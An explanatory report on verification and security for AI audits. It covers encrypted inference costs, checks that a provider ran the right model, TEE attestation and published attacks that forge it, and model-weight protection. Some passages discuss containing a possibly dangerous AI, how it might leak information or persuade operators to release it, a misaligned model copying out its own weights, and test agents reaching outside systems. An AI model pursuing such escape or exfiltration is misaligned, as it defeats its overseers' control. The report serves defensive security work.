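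Suppose a model has 32 layers and each needs 50 rounds of communication, for a total of 1,600 rounds. Between machines in the same building, with a round-trip delay of 0.02 milliseconds, the rounds take 0.03 seconds. Between distant cities, with a delay of 70 milliseconds, they take 112 seconds. Faster GPUs or more bandwidth wouldn't help, because the time is spent waiting for each message to arrive.

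*Beyond Latency* (2026), a comparison of MPC and FHE, uses these two delays and treats the longer one as the realistic case. MPC protects the secrets only if the parties don't pool their shares, which is hard to guarantee when one company runs all the servers in one place. An audit may be an exception, because the auditor and the developer have opposed interests and each would give away its own secret by pooling shares. So they could put their servers in neighbouring locked cages and get the short delay.

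The local computation is also slow. *Federated Inference* (2026) found that, with no network delay, even small neural networks ran far slower under MPC than without it.

### What private inference costs

The most useful measurements are for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The times in the table are for processing a short text once, which is enough to produce one token of an answer. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the fastest FHE run on a single data-centre GPU. It rebuilds a method from *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) and adds a compiler that divides the work among GPUs. The MPC figure is for SIGMA, a two-party system that *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* tested in February 2026.

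| Technique and source | Model | Secret tokens | Hardware | Time for one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHE, You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 128 | One H100; eight H100s | 94.5 s; 25.3 s |
| FHE, You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 128 | One A100; eight A100s | 156.7 s; 41.2 s |
| FHE, Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 128 | One H100 | 366.4 s |
| FHE, Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | The last 128 of 4,096 | Eight RTX 4090s | 85 s |
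| FHE, Zhang and colleagues | BERT-base | 128 | One H200 | 141 s, averaged over a batch |
| MPC, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms* | Llama-2-7B | 131 | A100 | 22.1 s |

You et al. don't give a time for the plain computation, but it can be estimated from how long a GPU takes to read all the weights from its memory, which it has to do at least once. At two bytes each, 8 billion weights take up 16 gigabytes, which an H100 reads in about 5 milliseconds. If the plain computation takes 5 to 10 milliseconds, FHE's overhead in time is roughly 10,000 to 20,000 times. The same reasoning gives an overhead of about 1,500 to 3,000 times for SIGMA on an A100. FlashProve and Sable have much smaller overheads for proving a computation, at 40 to 95 times.

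SIGMA's result over a long-distance network looks doubtful. With a delay of 60 milliseconds, the reported time rises only from 22.1 to 22.2 seconds, but a 32-layer model needs at least one exchange per layer, which would add about 2 seconds even before counting the rounds for softmax. Published long-distance times aren't always measured. *FuseFSS* (2026), for example, describes its own as projections from a network model. It also separately reports the time and storage for the one-use keys that its two servers need before each question arrives, so the time a user waits doesn't include preparing them.

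An overhead of 10,000 times may be acceptable for a test, which needs far less computation than a commercial service. A test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, at 94.5 seconds each, would take about 26 hours on one H100. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a dense model with 405 billion parameters would take about 1,330 GPU-hours. Peigné and colleagues' estimates imply a price of roughly $2 per GPU-hour, so the larger test would cost less than $3,000. The auditor could reduce the cost further by encrypting only the sensitive part of a long prompt, as Park and colleagues do.

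Written answers take much longer, since the model needs another pass for every token. SIGMA took 2,260 seconds, or about 38 minutes, to produce 100 tokens, so 1,000 answers of that length would take 26 days. A single task in which the model generates 10,000 tokens would take at least two and a half days. *Cachemir* (2026) shortens the later passes under FHE by storing the results for earlier tokens in encrypted form, but for its comparisons it calculates rival systems' times from operation counts instead of running them.

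Mixture-of-experts models pose a further difficulty, because a server that can't read a token can't determine which part of the network to run for it. Unless researchers solve this problem, the server would have to run the whole network for every token. For Llama 4 Maverick, that would multiply the computation by more than 20.

The existing systems also don't fully protect the model. Fan and colleagues treat the weights as public, and the auditor's computer does the first step, which is to look up each token's list of numbers in a table. If the model were secret, the developer would have to hand over that table or do the lookup under encryption. Fan and colleagues also assume that the server follows the protocol and only tries to learn what it can from the data it handles. The same test could run inside secure hardware with far less overhead if both sides trusted the chip.

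### Faster hardware

GPUs have already made encrypted inference much faster. In 2024, *Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model Inference via GPU-Accelerated Fully Homomorphic Encryption* reported that encrypted passes through GPT-2 ran more than 150 times faster on a GPU than on an ordinary processor. Better software has since added another large gain. THOR, an earlier FHE system, took 602 seconds for one pass through BERT-base on an A100. You et al. ran the same encrypted program on the same type of GPU in 24.6 seconds.

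Adding more GPUs helps less. In You and colleagues' tests with Llama-3-8B, eight GPUs were only 3.7 to 4 times as fast as one, because some steps have to wait for others and the GPUs spend time exchanging data. Like the older provers, the encrypted program makes little use of a GPU's matrix circuits, because it relies on exact integer arithmetic. An RTX PRO 6000 workstation card, which is much faster than an H100 at 32-bit integer arithmetic, took 85.3 seconds for the pass that took the H100 94.5 seconds. According to *Zephyr* (Seo and Min, 2026), most CKKS software also works with 64-bit numbers, which current GPUs are poorly suited to.

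Dedicated FHE chips could avoid these problems, but the best-known results come from simulated designs. Jayashankar and colleagues compared their measured GPU times with the published speeds of three such designs on smaller workloads. Their system matched CraterLake and came within 2.3 times of the speed of ARK and 4.4 times that of Cinnamon, which combines several chips. They consider such chips currently impractical for wide use because the chips require advanced manufacturing. Even if a real chip were 4.4 times as fast as today's best GPU systems, FHE would still multiply the computing time of a large language model by thousands.

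### Checking that the right model ran

Because FHE doesn't show which computation the server did, the developer could run the auditor's questions through a model with its dangerous knowledge removed. The auditor would then decrypt poor answers and could wrongly conclude that the original model lacks that knowledge. Jayashankar and colleagues explicitly leave such cheating out of their threat model. MPC has the same weakness, since a party can enter false weights at the start.

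*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* uses the secrecy of the prompt to check that the provider ran the right model. The user hides three extra tokens, called sentinels, at random positions in the encrypted prompt, and a mask keeps them from affecting the rest of the text. The user then checks the sentinels' scores against a table that a trusted party computed in advance from the genuine model. The provider can't tell which tokens are sentinels, so it has to run the right model on all of them. For a 128-token prompt, this adds about 2 percent to the work.

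The sentinels are very sensitive to a change of model. In tests on small Llama and Qwen models, rounding changed the scores by at most 10.91 on the researchers' distance measure, while a single step of fine-tuning on one example changed them by at least 471. The method is therefore suitable for catching a model altered after its safety tests, as long as the provider runs the altered model on every token.

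A provider could instead run the right model on most tokens and cheat on a few. If it skips one of 131 tokens, it has a 98 percent chance of avoiding all three sentinels. A second version of the protocol therefore mixes one of 100 secret patterns into every ordinary token, and a small trained program checks the output for that pattern, which it recognised about 99 percent of the time. If that rate applies to each token and errors are independent, an honest provider would fail on at least one of 128 tokens 72 percent of the time. The user could tolerate a few failures, but a dishonest provider could then skip a few tokens.

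The proposal's main advantage was speed, since SIGMA with these checks was about 15 times as fast as the prover zkLLM. The provers released in November are now faster than SIGMA. Sable proves a 32-billion-parameter model's computation at about 0.02 seconds per token, while SIGMA needs about 22 seconds per token for a much smaller model. Sentinels now make sense mainly where the parties already need FHE or MPC for privacy. The protocol also assumes public weights, so in an audit of a secret model, someone both sides trust would have to compute the table of genuine scores.

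### Developing an AI entirely under encryption

In 2010 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a much more ambitious proposal, to use FHE to contain an AI that might be dangerous. In later versions of the idea, developers would train and test the AI in encrypted form. A program, also running under encryption, would check whether the AI was safe. The key holders would decrypt the AI if it passed and delete it otherwise.

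The encryption would block escape routes that ordinary isolation may leave open. The computer's radio emissions and power use would depend only on encrypted data, so the AI couldn't leak information through them. It also couldn't persuade its operators to release it, because they couldn't read anything it wrote until it passed the test.

Critics object to the cost of FHE, which they estimate multiplies the computation required by 1,000 to 1,000,000. Measurements for Llama-3-8B fall within that range. At 10,000 times the computation, a $100 million training run would cost $1 trillion, and a run that normally takes three months would take 2,500 years on the same machines. The true overhead would probably be higher, because training would also require encrypting the weights and running a backward pass. Even if new chips cut the overhead to between 10 and 100 times, which the critics consider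 very optimistic, the run would cost $1 billion to $10 billion. A company that adopted the method would fall far behind its competitors.

FHE is extremely slow, but bootstrapping keeps its running time roughly proportional to the size of the computation. In Fan and colleagues' system, a typical layer took 11.1 seconds and all 32 layers took 366.4 seconds, about 33 times as long. One form of the objection therefore overstates the problem by claiming that running time grows exponentially with the number of sequential steps, which would rule out deep networks on any hardware.

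Defenders of the idea can reply that MPC would contain an AI in a similar way with less computation. Several governments or institutions could each hold one share of everything, so that none could read or release the AI alone. This would also answer the worry that a single key holder would have too much power. However, MPC's measured overhead for inference is still well over 1,000 times, and the parties could read or release the AI whenever enough of them agreed.

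In a more modest plan, developers would train the model normally and use encryption only for a few dangerous experiments on the finished model. A 10,000-fold overhead might be acceptable there, as it is for audits, but the AI would be uncontained throughout its training.

Neither reply solves the problem of the checking program. The key holders will decrypt a dangerous AI if the program fails to recognise it. If the program can recognise dangerous AIs, most of the safety comes from the check, and the encryption only guards against leaks until the check is done. A shielded room and machines with no network connection would stop most of those leaks at a tiny fraction of the cost. Encrypted development would be worth the expense only if the remaining leaks were a major part of the danger, but AI systems that companies connect to the internet and give real work have much easier ways to cause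 harm.

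## Trusted execution environments and hardware attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE), also called an enclave, could run the same secret audit as fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) with far less computation. For inference, the overhead is usually between 1 and 65 percent in GPU time, compared with roughly 10,000 times for FHE. A TEE is faster because it decrypts the data inside the chip and computes on it normally, but its guarantee therefore depends on the hardware being secure. Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly broken that security with cheap equipment and physical access to a server.

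### From start-up to the release of keys

A large model needs a processor and GPUs, so its TEE has two parts. On the processor, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a virtual machine, a software-defined computer that can share a physical server with others. The chip encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the server's own operating system never receives. Nvidia's Confidential Computing mode extends the protection to the GPU. An audit could then work as follows:

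1. The developer and the auditor agree on a program that loads the model, runs the tests and outputs only the score. They compute a hash of the program and the operating system it runs on.
2. The server starts a protected virtual machine with this software. The processor hashes the software as it loads, which is known as measured boot, and keeps the result (the measurement) where the server's owner shouldn't be able to change it.
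3. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement, using a key that the chip maker has certified. The GPU signs a similar report about its own state.
4. The developer and the auditor check the signatures and compare the measurement with the hash they agreed on.
5. If everything matches, the developer sends the key to its encrypted weights and the auditor sends the key to its encrypted tests. Both use connections that end inside the protected machine.
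6. The program decrypts the weights and the tests, runs the tests and releases the score.

Steps 3 and 4 are the attestation. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, stresses that attestation proves which code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct. If the agreed program had a bug that leaked the tests, it would still pass attestation. Both sides therefore have to inspect the program beforehand, which is easier if the program is small.

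### Where the time goes

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's arithmetic. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) multiplied large matrices on Nvidia's B300 GPU in this mode and reached 99.8 percent of normal speed. The GPU's memory is in the same package as the GPU, and the hardware blocks outside access to it instead of encrypting it. The delays arise when data or commands enter or leave the package.

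Confidential mode makes transfers between the processor and the GPU much slower. A GPU normally reads the server's main memory directly, but in confidential mode it can't read the protected machine's memory. Instead, the processor encrypts the data and copies it to a shared staging area, and the GPU fetches it from there and decrypts it. On the B300, this reduced the transfer speed from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second. The slowdown matters most at start-up, when the weights are loaded onto the GPU, because they stay there afterwards. Loading a model with 120 billion parameters took 287 seconds with standard software. Yin and Wang cut this to about 8 seconds with a loader that uses several protected channels at once.

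Each command to the GPU also takes longer. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that sending one command to a B200 takes 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. When they ran a 9-billion-parameter model with the inference program vLLM, it sent about 185 commands per step, where each step adds one token to every reply in progress. The extra delay was

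185 commands × about 12.3 microseconds ≈ 2.28 milliseconds per step

With eight requests at a time, a step normally took 4.51 milliseconds, so the overhead was about 50 percent. The delay per step is fixed, but steps take longer as the server handles more requests, so Asad and Grunseid project an overhead of about 15 percent at commercial loads. A program can also reduce the overhead by recording a sequence of commands once and having the GPU replay it with a single command. In an artificial test that replayed every step this way, the overhead fell from 141 percent to 4 percent.

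Waiting for data to be copied can take more time than the commands do. Inference programs usually prepare the next step while the GPU is still copying the latest tokens back to the processor. In confidential mode, the program has to wait until the copying finishes, leaving the GPU idle. This reduced the throughput of an 8-billion-parameter model by 34 to 39 percent in an unmodified version of the inference program SGLang. Asad and Grunseid then moved the waiting to a separate thread so that the main program could continue. With this change, a 72-billion-parameter model stayed within 0.6 percent of its normal throughput in the main test and lost 6.5 percent in the worst case.

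When a model is split across several GPUs, the GPUs exchange partial results in every layer. The B200 and B300 encrypt this traffic in confidential mode. On the B200, this mode reduces bandwidth by 10 to 18 percent and raises the delay for a small message from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, attribute the extra delay to the GPU's firmware, which has to set up each exchange. They measured nearly the same extra delay on the older H200, which doesn't encrypt these links, so encryption may not be the main cause. Using fewer GPUs reduces the slowdown. In Asad and Grunseid's main deployment test, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters lost about 3 percent of its throughput on eight GPUs and 1.5 percent on four.

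A new industry standard, TDISP, would let a GPU access the protected machine's memory directly and encrypt the traffic in hardware. This would remove the staging area, but the hardware and drivers that Asad and Grunseid used don't support it yet.

### Why published overheads disagree

Asad and Grunseid's results alone range from losses of about 1–3 percent for well-configured inference to 30–40 percent for standard software, on the same type of GPU. The low figures also depend on the workload. On eight GPUs, the 229-billion-parameter model lost about 3 percent with 2,048-token replies but 14.4 percent with 256-token replies. Most of the traffic between GPUs that causes the loss occurs while the model reads the prompt, so the loss is proportionally larger when the reply is short. Multiple-choice tests, which have long questions and very short answers, would probably have losses near the higher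 figure. Even so, a loss of 15 percent would hardly matter to an auditor.

Yin and Wang found that confidential mode reduced inference throughput on the B300 by 13 to 27 percent with vLLM's default settings. For one model, stopping vLLM from preparing the next step early raised throughput in confidential mode from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. Outside confidential mode, the same change lowered throughput from 4,522 to 4,153. Most of the remaining gap between 4,104 and 4,522 therefore came from the changed setting, and confidential mode itself accounted for a loss of only about 1 percent. The loss also nearly disappears when the server is not busy, falling to 1.1 percent in a test that capped the rate of requests. Most of these figures come from single runs on hardware that Yin and Wang have since returned, so small differences between them mean little.

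Percentage overhead can be higher on faster chips. The same software and workload lost about 10 percent on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26 percent on the much faster B300, because the fixed delays take up a larger share of a shorter step. Future GPUs could therefore have higher overheads than current ones unless Nvidia also speeds up the path between CPU and GPU.

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from how they calculate the loss. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports throughput gaps of 17.7 and 21.1 percent for two models on an H100. It divides the difference by the throughput in confidential mode, while the other studies divide it by the normal throughput. By the usual definition, the losses are 15.0 and 17.5 percent. The choice of denominator matters more for large losses; for example, a 39 percent loss of throughput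 is a 64 percent overhead in GPU time.

The highest figures are for training. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang et al., 2025) reports that training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average in confidential mode, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2. Combining the GPUs' messages into larger ones reduced the GPT-2-XL figure to 3.03 times. But Nvidia had not released the drivers for this setup, so the researchers wrote their own encryption routines for the GPU. They checked these against a real confidential system with only one GPU, which couldn't test the traffic between GPUs. GPT-2-XL also processed only one text at a time on each GPU, so each step had little computation to offset its 142 rounds of communication.

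On real hardware, the losses are much smaller. Asad and Grunseid found that training on eight B200s with 16-bit numbers took 11 to 13 percent longer. Verma and Drean measured throughput losses of 18 to 21 percent for full fine-tuning and 30 to 32 percent for LoRA, which does less arithmetic per step. Even the lowest of these exceeds the single-digit overhead that Peigné and colleagues ask for. None of the studies measured training across several servers, which all frontier runs require. Confidential mode currently prevents GPUs from exchanging data directly with the network, so the data has to pass through the CPUs at both ends. The overhead for a run on thousands of GPUs is therefore unknown and could be considerably higher.

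| Source | Hardware | Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Four; eight B200s | Tuned inference with long replies | 1.5%; about 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Inference with unmodified SGLang | 34–39% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Inference with default vLLM settings | 13–27% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Inference at a fixed request rate | 15.0%; 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training with 16-bit numbers | 10–12% |
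| Verma and Drean | Eight H200s; eight B300s | Fine-tuning | 18–32% |
| Lee and colleagues | Four GPUs, emulated encryption | Training GPT-2-XL, default; tuned | 98%; 67% |

Three of the five studies come from companies with a stake in the technology. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if customers think the overhead is low. Yin and Wang work for Phala, which makes the software that launched the protected machines in their study. Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which sells inference inside TEEs. All three pairs published poor results for standard software, which makes their work more credible but also advertises their skill at tuning. The figure of 1 to 3 percent is plausible, since Verma and Drean also saw delays between tokens rise by only about 1 percent with software adapted for confidential mode. It would be more convincing if a group without a commercial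 interest reproduced the result.

### What one still has to trust

According to the AMD primer, a user of SEV-SNP trusts that AMD put no backdoor in the chip, keeps its root keys secure, distributes genuine certificates and writes firmware without exploitable flaws. TDX users must trust Intel in much the same way, and anyone using a confidential GPU must trust Nvidia too. Yin and Wang found that when several B300 GPUs work together, the server's owner runs the software that controls the switches between them, and attestation doesn't cover that software.

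Firmware has been a weak point. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack on AMD's technology that needs no physical access. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, it let a malicious cloud operator gain full access to a protected machine's memory and forge attestation reports. AMD responded with firmware updates. In May, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) described how researchers used software alone to extract the secret from which one generation of AMD server chips derives its signing keys. This is more serious than an ordinary flaw, because whoever holds that secret could presumably make a vulnerable chip appear fully updated.

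The physical attacks use a small device placed between the processor and its memory modules. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built one for under $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers, which let them sign false reports for machines with no protection. They also ran AI workloads outside any TEE while passing Nvidia's attestation, using a report from a GPU in a different computer. This matters for AI verification because an attacker could use a single compromised server to fake attestation for many others.

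The underlying weakness is that when a server chip writes the same data to the same place in memory twice, the encrypted version looks the same both times, which gives an observer clues about the contents. Intel's older chips for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but they could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel accepted weaker encryption in its server chips to protect up to a terabyte. Chuang and colleagues say Intel told them that a software update cannot change how existing processors encrypt memory.

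*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., September 2026) showed that an attacker can also make the processor accept outdated memory contents as current. This works because the old data still decrypts correctly and the chip cannot check its age. The researchers used this to forge attestation reports on Intel's TDX. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on AMD's chips was more limited and that the device used in the attack costs under $200. The attacker needs only brief physical access to the server but must also control its software, as the server's owner normally does.

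Intel and AMD both regard such attacks as outside the protection they offer. Intel states in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research doesn't change its position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations, for the same reason. Both companies responded similarly to DDRop. Their responses are consistent with what they had promised, since they designed the technology for data centres whose operators guard the machines. But many people use it because they don't want to trust the operator.

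Attestation also doesn't show where a machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker could divert a connection meant for a genuine protected server to a compromised one without the user noticing. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. One remedy is to accept only specific chips known to be in secure buildings. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that organisations vouch for protected machines, and notes that closely guarded data centres are harder to attack because someone has to install the device on the machine. Either remedy requires the user to trust whoever vouches for the building.

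### Why custody matters more between rival states

A company that rents a server from a large cloud firm can probably accept these weaknesses. The cloud firm has little to gain from attacking one customer's machine and would lose a lot of business if anyone found out. The customer's main worries are other tenants, hackers and dishonest employees working remotely. A TEE with sound firmware gives useful protection against all three, and the data centre's guards keep most other people away from the hardware.

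Under a treaty, the state that holds the machine is also the one suspected of cheating. It employs the guards, can work on the hardware for months and has far more money than the academics who built these devices. Intel and AMD have said that they don't protect against such an attacker. Cankaya's doubts about commercial chip makers also apply, especially for China, since Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies. The United States would have to believe that Chinese laboratories hadn't extracted keys from the chips they hold.

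The two states could keep the machines in a room they both guard, as some proposals for off-chip monitoring suggest. This would make physical attacks much harder, but the guarantee would then depend on the guards at least as much as on the chip. Joint guarding also wouldn't resolve doubts about the chip maker.

A regulator checking a domestic company is in a better position. The company could attack its own servers, but it would have to involve technical staff who might report it, and it would face legal penalties. The regulator could also insist that audits run on a machine held by a cloud firm both sides trust. If the developer hosted the audit, it could attack the machine to read the secret tests, and if the auditor hosted it, the developer's weights would be at risk. TEEs are probably already good enough for audits of this kind, provided the chips are on an approved list and have current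 firmware.

### Services in use and trials for safety

Several large companies already run AI services inside TEEs or similar hardware, mainly to protect users' privacy. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. It uses Apple's own chips, and Apple records the servers' software in a public log that outside researchers can check. A user's device encrypts each request so that only servers running software from the log can read it. Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips, at first for features on Pixel phones. Meta's Private Processing is a similar system for AI features in WhatsApp. SC Media lists it among the systems affected by the diversion flaw.

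These services show that attestation can work at a very large scale, but they solve an easier problem than a safety audit does. They are meant to keep users' messages from the company's own staff, and the company making this promise also runs the machines. Apple and Google also design the main chips. Users still benefit because secret access becomes harder and riskier for the company, but a regulator who suspects the company itself would get much weaker assurance.

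Companies could extend the same attestation systems to support safety. An attested program could hash the model's weights as it loads them, and customers could then check that a reply came from the model that passed its safety tests. This would add far less overhead than zero-knowledge provers do, and the model could run in its normal floating-point form. However, customers would have to trust the chip makers, and trust the operator to keep the machines secure.

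In 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a design for confidential inference, in which users' data would stay encrypted except inside a small, trusted part of the system. Similar methods could help protect the model's weights from theft, which is directly relevant to safety. The work was early research and did not describe a service that customers could use.

Trials of safety evaluations have been much smaller. The non-profit OpenMined tested an evaluation inside a TEE with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, using public stand-ins for the secret model and tests. The research prototype Attestable Audits ran standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, inside a TEE. Both trials suggest that the procedure works, but neither used a frontier developer's secret weights and an auditor's sensitive tests in the same TEE. Doing so would better test whether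 the two sides can agree on the software and trust each other's custody.

Auditors may also want to examine a model's internal workings as well as score its answers. Verma and Drean mention a project with the think tank Pour Demain that ran tools for this inside a TEE. The tools had to send every command to the GPU separately, which is the slowest way to work in confidential mode. In Verma and Drean's tests with vLLM, sending commands this way added 25 to 35 percentage points to the overhead of generating text. An auditor could easily tolerate this slowdown. The developer may have a stronger objection, because the more an auditor can see of the model's internal values, the more the results could reveal about the weights. The agreed program would therefore have to limit what leaves the protected machine, and the developer and the auditor may disagree about where to set that limit.

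## Isolation, least privilege and protection of model weights

A secure chip can hide weights from the company that runs the machine, but it doesn't stop someone who has stolen the login of an employee with permission to copy the weights. Developers guard against this kind of theft mostly with methods that banks and armed forces have used for decades. These methods need very little extra computation. Their main drawback is that researchers have to wait for approvals, work without internet access, or give up unvetted tools.

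### Keeping the weights in

Isolation puts the machines that hold the weights on a separate network and blocks every connection except those specifically allowed. The strictest form is an air gap, in which the network has no outside connections.

Least privilege reduces the number of people and programs that can reach the weights, so an attacker has fewer accounts worth stealing. Two-person approval limits the damage any one of those accounts can do. In a May 2025 report on its security measures, Anthropic says that employees who need access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval, and that the permission expires automatically. A thief would therefore have to compromise two people, or get the second to approve a request without much thought.

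A cap on outgoing data makes use of the size of the weights, as do the limits on hidden channels that Cankaya proposes for treaty inspections. The time needed to copy the weights is

time = size of the weights in bits ÷ cap in bits per second

A lower cap on transfer speed gives defenders more time to notice that a model is being stolen. A one-terabyte model has 8 × 10¹² bits, so copying it takes 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, about the speed of a fast home connection, and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

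Both times are for a thief who copies the whole file from one place. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 would shrink the file to a quarter of its size and cut the 93 days to 23, though it would make the model somewhat worse. If the developer keeps copies in 100 clusters, each with its own cap of 1 megabit per second, a thief who controlled all of them could take a different part from each and finish in less than a day.

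Caps on outgoing data also work much better for models a company uses internally than for models it sells. A public service that produced 10 million tokens a second, at about 4 bytes each, would have to send out 40 megabytes of text a second. At that rate, a terabyte of weights could leave in about seven hours. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that a cap protects the weights only if they are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. It suggests reducing those outputs, for instance by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers cross the boundary.

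A cap does not protect the ideas behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass on a training technique. A rival that learned enough of these techniques could train a similar model without stealing any weights.

### RAND's five levels

In 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which gave the field a common scale. The report lists 38 distinct ways to attack a developer, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive is one of the co-authors. It then defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should withstand:

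- **SL1:** amateurs.
- **SL2:** professional hackers looking for easy targets.
- **SL3:** criminal syndicates and insiders.
- **SL4:** the ordinary operations of the most capable state hacking agencies.
- **SL5:** those agencies' top-priority operations.

The difference between SL4 and SL5 is large. Thiergart and colleagues describe an SL5 attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, using access that a state has built up over decades.

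### What developers have in place

Anthropic activated ASL-3, a level of protection on its own scale, in May 2025. The standard included more than 100 new security controls, most of them common practice elsewhere, such as two-person approval and software that lets employees' devices run only approved programs. It also capped the rate of outgoing data, which was more unusual. Anthropic did not publish the caps and called them preliminary, but expected them to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult. It said that setting them had improved its ability to detect attacks by forcing it to find out what data was leaving its systems.

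The standard covers criminal groups, corporate spies and untargeted attacks by states. It excludes states that target the company specifically and "sophisticated" insiders, which Anthropic defines as anyone who has or can request access to systems that process weights. Two-person approval makes theft harder for these insiders, but the company doesn't claim it can stop them.

This scope had not changed much by August 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's 186-page report, lists ten controls on access to weights, including caps, two-person approval and hourly logins for the most powerful cloud accounts. The public version of the report redacts caveats on six of them. Anthropic still excludes state attacks that use previously unknown software flaws, and says that no frontier developer can currently withstand them. It expects the problem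 to get harder because it keeps adding computing sites with uneven security and because better AI also helps attackers.

These are Anthropic's statements about its own security. It says outside auditors reviewed the initial design of its ASL-3 controls, but a design review doesn't show how well the controls work every day. The weaknesses it admits are more informative than the controls it lists, since it had little reason to overstate the weaknesses.

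### What takes years

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 with security engineers from AI developers, government specialists and data centre companies. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on measures that developers can't add quickly.

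The design centres on "weight enclaves", groups of machines that hold the weights inside a larger air-gapped network. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, so the limit holds even if an attacker controls all the software. The draft doesn't set a rate, so each organisation would calculate one from the size of its models. Only tested and signed code can run in an enclave. The AI's own research experiments run outside it, in confined environments on the larger network. The draft treats a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider. According to the draft, most defences against states would also help against such a model.

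The buildings would follow the US intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold secret material, with shielding against radio emissions, double-door entrances and no wireless devices. At least two authorised people would have to be present at all times. Developers would also need new chips, because current AI chips rely on the host processor for part of their protection and their makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against. Chip makers need years to add the missing protections, so developers have to ask for them while the chips are still being designed.

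Money and planning may not be enough to overcome some obstacles. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet employees well enough without government help. They also don't know whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand attacks by a state. If not, developers would have to move large files between enclaves on encrypted drives. A one-terabyte drive delivered once a day carries as much data as a steady 93-megabit-per-second link, but machines training a model together normally exchange results every few seconds.

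| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Main burden on research |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval | In use at Anthropic | Waiting for a colleague; access that expires |
| Running only approved programs | In use on Anthropic's devices; much stricter in the SL5 draft | New code has to wait for tests and a signature |
| Caps on outgoing data | In use at Anthropic, at undisclosed rates | Large transfers need planning |
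| Air-gapped research network | Prototype at Anthropic | No internet; all outside data needs screening |
| Shielded buildings | Years of construction | No phones or laptops with wireless; escorted visitors |
| Chips that protect weights from their own host | Years of chip design | Dependence on a few suppliers |
| Vetting close to government clearance | May need new legal powers | Slower hiring; close monitoring of staff |

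### How much isolation slows research

The SL5 draft bans interactive coding inside the enclaves. Researchers often work this way, running a few lines of code, looking at the result and changing the next few lines. Those who study a model's internal workings need direct access to the weights, so under the draft they would have to use code that had been tested and signed in advance. The rule could therefore slow some safety research more than other work.

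Nobody has published a measurement of this slowdown. Anthropic set out to measure it by building a mock research environment under extreme security. In May 2026, it postponed the project's first phase from mid-May to the end of September so that staff could work on more general security improvements. It also said that early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. By October, it had built a prototype and run workloads in it to test how much productivity fell, but its update gave no figure. The company had not focused on matching physical security. It plans to run some models in isolated environments soon and aims to complete most of its wider list of security improvements by July 2027.

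This scepticism is compatible with the task force's target, which is at least a year later. But if both are right, the most capable models could exist before the protections designed for them.

### Configuration and staffing

In 2026, AI developers disclosed that agents under test had reached external computer systems, in several cases because someone had misconfigured the test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to block internet access by default, check the configuration before every evaluation, keep access keys outside the environment, and monitor each run as it happens. Most of this is standard advice in computer security, which suggests that the difficulty lies largely in following it.

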